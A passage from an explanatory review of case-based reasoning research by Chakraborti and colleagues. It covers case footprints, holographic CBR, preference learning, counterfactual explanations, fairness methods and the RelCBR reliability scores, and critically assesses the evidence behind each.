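| 2, 1, 1 | 15.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

Better weights, better rules and a better vocabulary each reduced the number of cases needed. When the program described each case by C and a combined feature, 6A + 3B, the footprint fell from 18 to 9.2. With the exact rule, any case could in principle solve any other, but 11 cases remained, probably because the program adapts only the nearest case.

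Ganesan and Chakraborti conclude that adaptation works better with a good similarity measure. Their example is a still simpler rule, which was worth 0.6 cases with equal weights and 8.6 with the weights 3, 2, 1. But those weights were worth 8.6 cases without any rule, so the rule added nothing to them. Most of the results in the table suggest the opposite of the paper's conclusion. The exact rule saved seven cases when the weights were poor and less than one when they were good.

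The gains were smaller on most of the real data. For predicting the fuel use of 392 cars, the best result came from emphasising the car's weight and adding an adaptation rule, which cut the footprint from 304 to 291. Emphasising engine displacement as well raised it to 298. For 506 Boston housing records, three common-sense rules cut the footprint from 413 to 382, but changing the similarity weights as well made it larger again.

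The result was clearer for text. Latent semantic indexing (LSI) cut the footprint of RELPOL, one of the collections from Chakraborti's thesis, from 1,276 cases to 670. It reduced the footprint of HARDWARE, where the classes share more vocabulary, only from 564 to 497.

Ganesan and Chakraborti also added noise to the artificial data to imitate subjects without a reliable theory. The extra knowledge saved fewer cases as the noise rose from 1% to 10%, and also when the user demanded more accurate answers. These comparisons treat every footprint case as equally valuable and leave out the effort of acquiring the knowledge, so a rule that saves seven cases may not be worth adding if an expert needs a month to write it.

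### Holographic case-based reasoning

In most CBR systems, a case is a record that one central program finds and adapts. In *Holographic Case-Based Reasoning*, Ganesan and Chakraborti (2020) gave each case its own knowledge of the cases around it. That knowledge can include a local similarity measure, links to other cases, and procedures for redirecting a problem or adding a new case.

They tested one version on 101 animals in seven classes. For example, the program might already have a case for a dogfish when it receives a dolphin. The central program finds that the dogfish is the most similar case and passes the dolphin to it. The dogfish's own procedure wrongly predicts "fish", so it prompts an expert for a difference between the two animals, and the expert answers that a dolphin feeds its young on milk. The program stores the dolphin as a new case and adds the answer to the dogfish record,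 with a link to the dolphin. If a later animal is passed to the dogfish but feeds its young on milk, the program can then pass it to the dolphin. If the prediction had been right, the program could have left the dolphin out of the case base.

With an average of 67.3 training animals, this version kept 13.3 cases and classified 97.0% of the test animals correctly. An ordinary CBR program scored 96.2% with all 67.3 cases and 94.3% with a footprint of 13.6 cases. The difference between 94.3% and 97.0% is only about three animals out of 101. The holographic program also had expert help, provided by the two researchers, while the ordinary program had none. The test shows that a few well-chosen remarks can replace many stored cases, at least in a subject this orderly.

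The second version needs no expert. For each case, the program trains a small statistical model on the ten nearest neighbours and uses it to make predictions. Ganesan and Chakraborti tested this by predicting the performance of 209 computer processors and classifying 178 wines. Many cases had higher retention scores than in an ordinary system. On the processor data, the holographic program also stayed more accurate than the ordinary one as they deleted cases. Some of this advantage probably comes from the deleted cases, because the remaining models had already been trained on them.

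The name "holographic" comes from an analogy with the brain. Karl Lashley found that rats could still run a maze they had learned, whichever part of their brains he cut out. Karl Pribram proposed that memories are spread through the brain rather than each having a fixed place. For the effects of brain injuries on people, Ganesan and Chakraborti quote Michael Talbot's popular book *The Holographic Universe*, which is weak evidence. They also compare their cases to employees who know each other's skills and can pass work on without asking a manager, and to living cells, which carry the design of the whole organism. None of their experiments tested whether people remember in this way. They left for later how a program should reorganise its links over time, which would matter a great deal for a model of human memory.

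A 2021 paper with Renganathan Subramanian and Deepak Padmanabhan, *Towards Richer Realizations of Holographic CBR*, continued the project.

### Fast and slow thinking

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. *Case Based Reasoning as a Model for Cognitive Artificial Intelligence* (Craw and Aamodt, 2018) connected this distinction to CBR. Reusing the solution of a similar case is fast, and it works well when similar problems have similar solutions. When they don't, the program needs a slower process, such as complicated adaptation.

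Srashti Kaurav, Ganesan, Padmanabhan and Chakraborti turned the comparison into working programs in two 2021 papers. For fast thinking, they used either a trained machine learning model or a small CBR system that looks at only a few features of a problem. For slow thinking, they used a full CBR system. They built two models that switched between fast and slow thinking in different ways, and a third in which adaptation was the slow step.

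The combinations made more accurate decisions on real-world data. This supports using a quick method alongside a more thorough one, but it is weak evidence for or against Kahneman's theory, because a program can benefit from two methods whether or not people think in two ways.

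## Work on explanation, user preferences, fairness and circularity

Several of the research questions on Chakraborti's homepage are about how programs and people should work together. He suggests that a program that asks people for help with hard cases may also need to represent its knowledge in a form they can inspect. His camera-shop question, about ideas that change during a conversation, is relevant to his work on recommender systems.

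### Learning what a shopper wants

In 2018, Anbarasu Sekar, Devi Ganesan and Chakraborti published *Why Did Naethan Pick Android over Apple?*, on learning people's preferences from the trade-offs they make when choosing between products. Most people can say which of two phones they would rather have, even though few can say what an extra hour of battery life is worth to them. dblp also lists a 2023 journal article by Sekar and Chakraborti that applies trade-offs to session-based recommenders, which work mainly from what a shopper does during the current visit.

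A customer's choices can show roughly how much they value battery life. Suppose one phone costs 20,000 rupees and runs for 30 hours, and another costs 26,000 rupees and runs for 42. A customer who picks the second is willing to pay 6,000 rupees for 12 more hours, so an hour is worth at least 500 rupees to them. The assistant then offers a third phone, which costs 34,000 rupees and runs for 50 hours, and the customer turns it down. Eight more hours were not worth another 8,000 rupees to them, so an hour is worth at most 1,000.

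A program can now recommend a phone that costs 24,000 rupees and runs for 41 hours, because the customer's current choice runs for only one hour longer and costs 2,000 rupees more, which is over their limit for an extra hour. But the program can't predict whether they would prefer a phone that costs 30,000 rupees and runs for 47 hours, which is 800 rupees for each hour beyond their current choice, so it is useful to ask. Asking about a phone that was both cheaper and longer-lasting would reveal little, since almost everyone would choose it.

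When products differ in more features, it is harder to infer a customer's preferences from a single choice. If the second phone also had a better camera, the customer might have paid the 6,000 rupees for the camera, the battery or both. The program could then infer only a region of possible preferences. Sekar and Chakraborti had written about learning such a region in a 2016 workshop paper.

The arithmetic also assumes that the customer's preferences stay the same. Someone who learns halfway through the conversation that a phone can charge in 20 minutes may stop caring much about battery life, which would make their earlier choices misleading. The program would have to work out which choices to ignore. People also choose for reasons that aren't on the list of features, such as what their friends use.

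### Explaining a decision by what would change it

*Counterfactuals as Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Sarathi K, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) explains a program's decisions using features whose effect has a known direction. For example, a higher income should help a loan applicant, and a larger loan should count against them. Most features of a phone also have a direction, since buyers want more battery life and a lower price. Chakraborti and his frequent co-author Deepak Padmanabhan both contributed to the paper.

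A program that rejects a loan application can explain the decision by showing a similar applicant who was also rejected. A counterfactual explanation is more useful because it shows what change would have led to approval, such as a slightly smaller loan.

A classifier is monotonic in income if a rise in income, with everything else unchanged, never makes approval less likely. Ordinary machine learning doesn't guarantee this. A classifier trained on a few hundred loans may approve someone at one income and reject the same person at a higher one, and a counterfactual could then list a lower income as a way to get approved.

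Monotonicity also speeds up the search. Suppose the program rejects an applicant at an income of 30,000 and would approve them at 50,000. If it still rejects them at 40,000, it can ignore lower incomes and try 45,000 next. Ten such steps can search about 1,000 possible incomes. If the highest income in the data doesn't lead to approval, the program can stop searching incomes immediately. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) had already used the same property to compute formal explanations in time that grows linearly with the classifier's running time.

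Sarathi K and colleagues first use old cases to decide which features to change. Their program looks for pairs of cases that had opposite outcomes and differ noticeably in no more than three features. It picks pairs containing the rejected case most similar to the new one, and varies the features that differ within those pairs.

Suppose these are the applicant's income, now 3,000 a month, and a co-applicant's, now 1,000. The classifier might approve the loan at 5,000 and 1,000, at 4,000 and 1,500, or at 3,500 and 2,500. It would also approve it at 4,500 and 1,500, but that is more than necessary. The program looks for combinations that are just enough and returns up to five, so the applicant can choose the most practical.

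They compared this with a 2020 method by Keane and Smyth, which starts by copying values from the successful case in the pair. The data covered 614 loan applications, 178 wines, and 1,470 employees who might leave their company. The table shows the percentage of queries for which each method found a counterfactual by changing up to three features.

| Data | Keane and Smyth, ordinary classifier | Keane and Smyth, monotonic | New method, ordinary classifier | New method, monotonic |
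| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loans | 11.8 | 20.4 | 34.4 | 41.7 |
| Wines | 32.9 | 29.4 | 89.4 | 82.4 |
| Employees | 5.1 | 3.1 | 88.0 | 60.2 |

The new method explained far more decisions, and its suggestions were usually closer to the original case. Most of the improvement came from the new search. Making the classifier monotonic helped on loans but reduced coverage on the other two datasets, by 28 points for employees. That loss may be acceptable, since the scores don't measure whether the advice makes sense. Sarathi K and colleagues admit that they may have set some of the directions for the wines wrongly because they lacked expert knowledge.

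Even the best version had no advice for more than half of the loan queries. Sarathi K and colleagues say that plausibility is no longer a concern for features with a clear direction, because every value between the lowest and highest in the data is valid. But they also give doubling one's salary as an example of implausible advice, and a doubled salary can easily fall within that range. The counterfactuals describe only the classifier, so a pay rise that changes its prediction that an employee will leave might not make the employee stay.

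### Whether cases are easy to understand

Sarathi K and colleagues did not test their explanations on people. This is common in CBR, where many researchers regard a similar past case as an explanation in itself. In *Empowering Explainable Artificial Intelligence Through Case-Based Reasoning* (2025), Pradeep, Caro-Martínez and Wijekoon review 101 articles and credit CBR with a "naturally interpretable structure". They still want systems to justify their choice and use of a case, and warn that case bases need careful maintenance.

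Some experimental evidence supports the claim. In a 2003 study by Cunningham and colleagues, people saw predictions of whether drinkers leaving a pub were over the legal alcohol limit. They found the predictions much more convincing when explained with a similar case than with a rule. Doyle and colleagues later found cases useful in medical settings too.

*Cases are King*, by Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, describes both studies and reports another that used the pub data, with 89 participants. Each participant rated explanations of 12 predictions, about half of which were wrong. The program always showed the most similar past drinker. Sometimes it added a summary of the similarities, as a table or text, and sometimes it added the most similar drinker on the other side of the limit.

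All four formats got positive ratings on average, but the one with the opposing case did worst. The version with a table scored 0.3 to 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale for how good, convincing and trustworthy it seemed. This suggests some caution about counterfactuals, which also show people a case with the opposite outcome, but it isn't a direct test because the opposing case was a different drinker, not an altered version of the same one. Warren and colleagues tested counterfactuals on drinking and driving, and found that they helped people predict what a system would do slightly better than causal explanations did.

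It is less clear that cases help people notice mistakes. Participants in the study by Gates and colleagues did not know which predictions were wrong. Their ratings depended partly on whether the prediction was correct, but the researchers do not conclude that wrong predictions got lower ratings. Doyle and colleagues found that opposing cases were useful when people thought a recommendation was incorrect, which is when an explanation matters most. An explanation could therefore be safer even if people like it less.

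Gates and colleagues also found that ratings did not improve when participants could follow how the program searched for the case. They see this as encouraging for systems whose similarity measure is a neural network that nobody can inspect. It could equally mean that people rarely ask why they are seeing one case and not another. Nearly all the participants had a scientific or technical background, and no group saw an explanation without a case. The study is good evidence that people with this background accept cases as explanations, but weaker evidence that cases help them understand the system.

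### Making decisions fairer between groups

A past case can also be a bad precedent. Suppose a lender approved 60 of every 100 men who applied and 30 of every 100 women. A program that copies the outcomes of similar past applications will probably repeat much of this gap. Removing sex from the records may not help if other details, such as occupation, differ between men and women.

In 2023, Shania Mitra, Ditty Mathew, Padmanabhan and Chakraborti proposed three ways to reduce such gaps. They worked with yes-or-no decisions about two groups and aimed for parity of outcomes, meaning that both groups get the favourable decision at the same rate. In the loan example, parity would reduce the gap from 30 percentage points to zero.

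The three methods act at different points in the CBR process. Label flipping changes the outcomes of some stored cases before the program uses them, for example by turning a woman's rejection into an approval. Case weighting gives some stored cases more influence on retrieval. Weighted adaptation gives some retrieved cases more weight when the program turns them into a decision. If the program retrieves two rejections and one approval, an ordinary vote rejects the applicant, but if the approval counts for 2.5 votes, the applicant is approved.

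On several widely used datasets, the methods made decisions significantly fairer with little loss of accuracy. How much that loss matters depends on what the data records. If the "correct" answers are the decisions of a biased lender, a program that corrects the bias will look less accurate. If the answers record who repaid a loan, lower accuracy means making more bad loans or turning away more good applicants. Parity alone does not determine which people in each group get the loans.

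The four researchers were considering combining the methods and extending them to more than two groups. Any combination would need care if the program also explains its decisions by showing old cases. After label flipping, it could cite an approval that never happened. Changes to retrieval are less misleading, but they still affect which cases people see.

### Judging cases by unreliable neighbours

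Some stored cases are wrong because of a typing error or a bad diagnosis. A common way to find them is to check whether a case's neighbours, the stored cases most similar to it, can solve it. But a correct case looks wrong if its neighbours are bad, and a bad case looks fine if its neighbours share the same error.

In 2022, Adwait Parsodkar, Padmanabhan and Chakraborti proposed RelCBR, a method that treats a case as reliable if its reliable neighbours can solve it. This definition is circular, because a case's score depends on its neighbours' scores, which in turn depend on its own. The idea came from research on truth discovery, where a source is reliable if it gives trustworthy answers, and an answer is trustworthy if reliable sources support it.

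A simplified calculation shows how a program can deal with the circle. Suppose six flats should all cost the same per square metre, but someone has recorded the two smallest at double the price. The program compares each flat with the three nearest to it in size and starts by trusting them all equally. In every round, a flat's new score is:

total score of the neighbours that agree with it / total score of all its neighbours

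| Flat size (square metres) | Recorded price | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 39 and 40 | Wrong | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 50 | Right | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 63, 65 and 70 | Right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Round 1 is the ordinary neighbour test, and it doesn't separate the 50-square-metre flat from the two wrong ones. That flat disagrees with both of them and agrees only with the 63-square-metre flat. As the wrong flats lose credibility, their disagreement counts for less, and the 50-square-metre flat's score rises towards 1.

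The program can send low-scoring cases to an expert for checking or give them less weight in new decisions. Parsodkar reports that RelCBR did significantly better than the comparison methods at both regression and classification. *k-Most-Influential Neighbours* (Mallen and Bridge, 2024) also combines reliability with similarity to limit the damage from bad data.

However, errors can support each other. Suppose the person who entered the data had doubled the prices of two more flats, at 41 and 42 square metres. The four wrongly priced flats would be each other's nearest neighbours and would all keep a score of 1. The correctly priced flat at 50 square metres would have three wrongly priced neighbours and score 0. Running the calculation for longer would not help, because it is impossible to tell from the prices alone which group is wrong. Parsodkar points out that the circularity disappears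 if an expert supplies the missing knowledge, which is a good reason for a program to ask for help.

Parsodkar sees similar circularity elsewhere in CBR. A program with several similarity measures could rely on those whose rankings agree with those of other measures it relies on. Deciding which cases to keep is also circular, because a case's value depends on whether other cases can replace it, and they can do so only if the program keeps them. Mathew and Chakraborti's retention score already used this kind of calculation.

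The title of a 2025 article in *AI and Ethics* by Padmanabhan, Parsodkar, Vishnu Nair and Chakraborti calls circularity a "pathway" to incorporating emergence in data-driven algorithms. An emergent property belongs to a whole system and not to any of its parts, as a traffic jam belongs to no single car. The flats' reliability scores are a modest example, because no record contains its own score and a change to one flat's price can affect the scores of flats that are not its direct neighbours.

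This is emergence only in a weak sense, since anyone with the prices and the formula can work out the result. Emergence also doesn't make a result more trustworthy, because the four wrong flats would get their perfect scores in the same way. It could also make decisions about people harder to explain. If a lender used such scores, an applicant's rejection might depend on the records of neighbours, and of the neighbours' neighbours. A counterfactual explanation might then have to be that the loan would have been approved if a stranger's record had been different.
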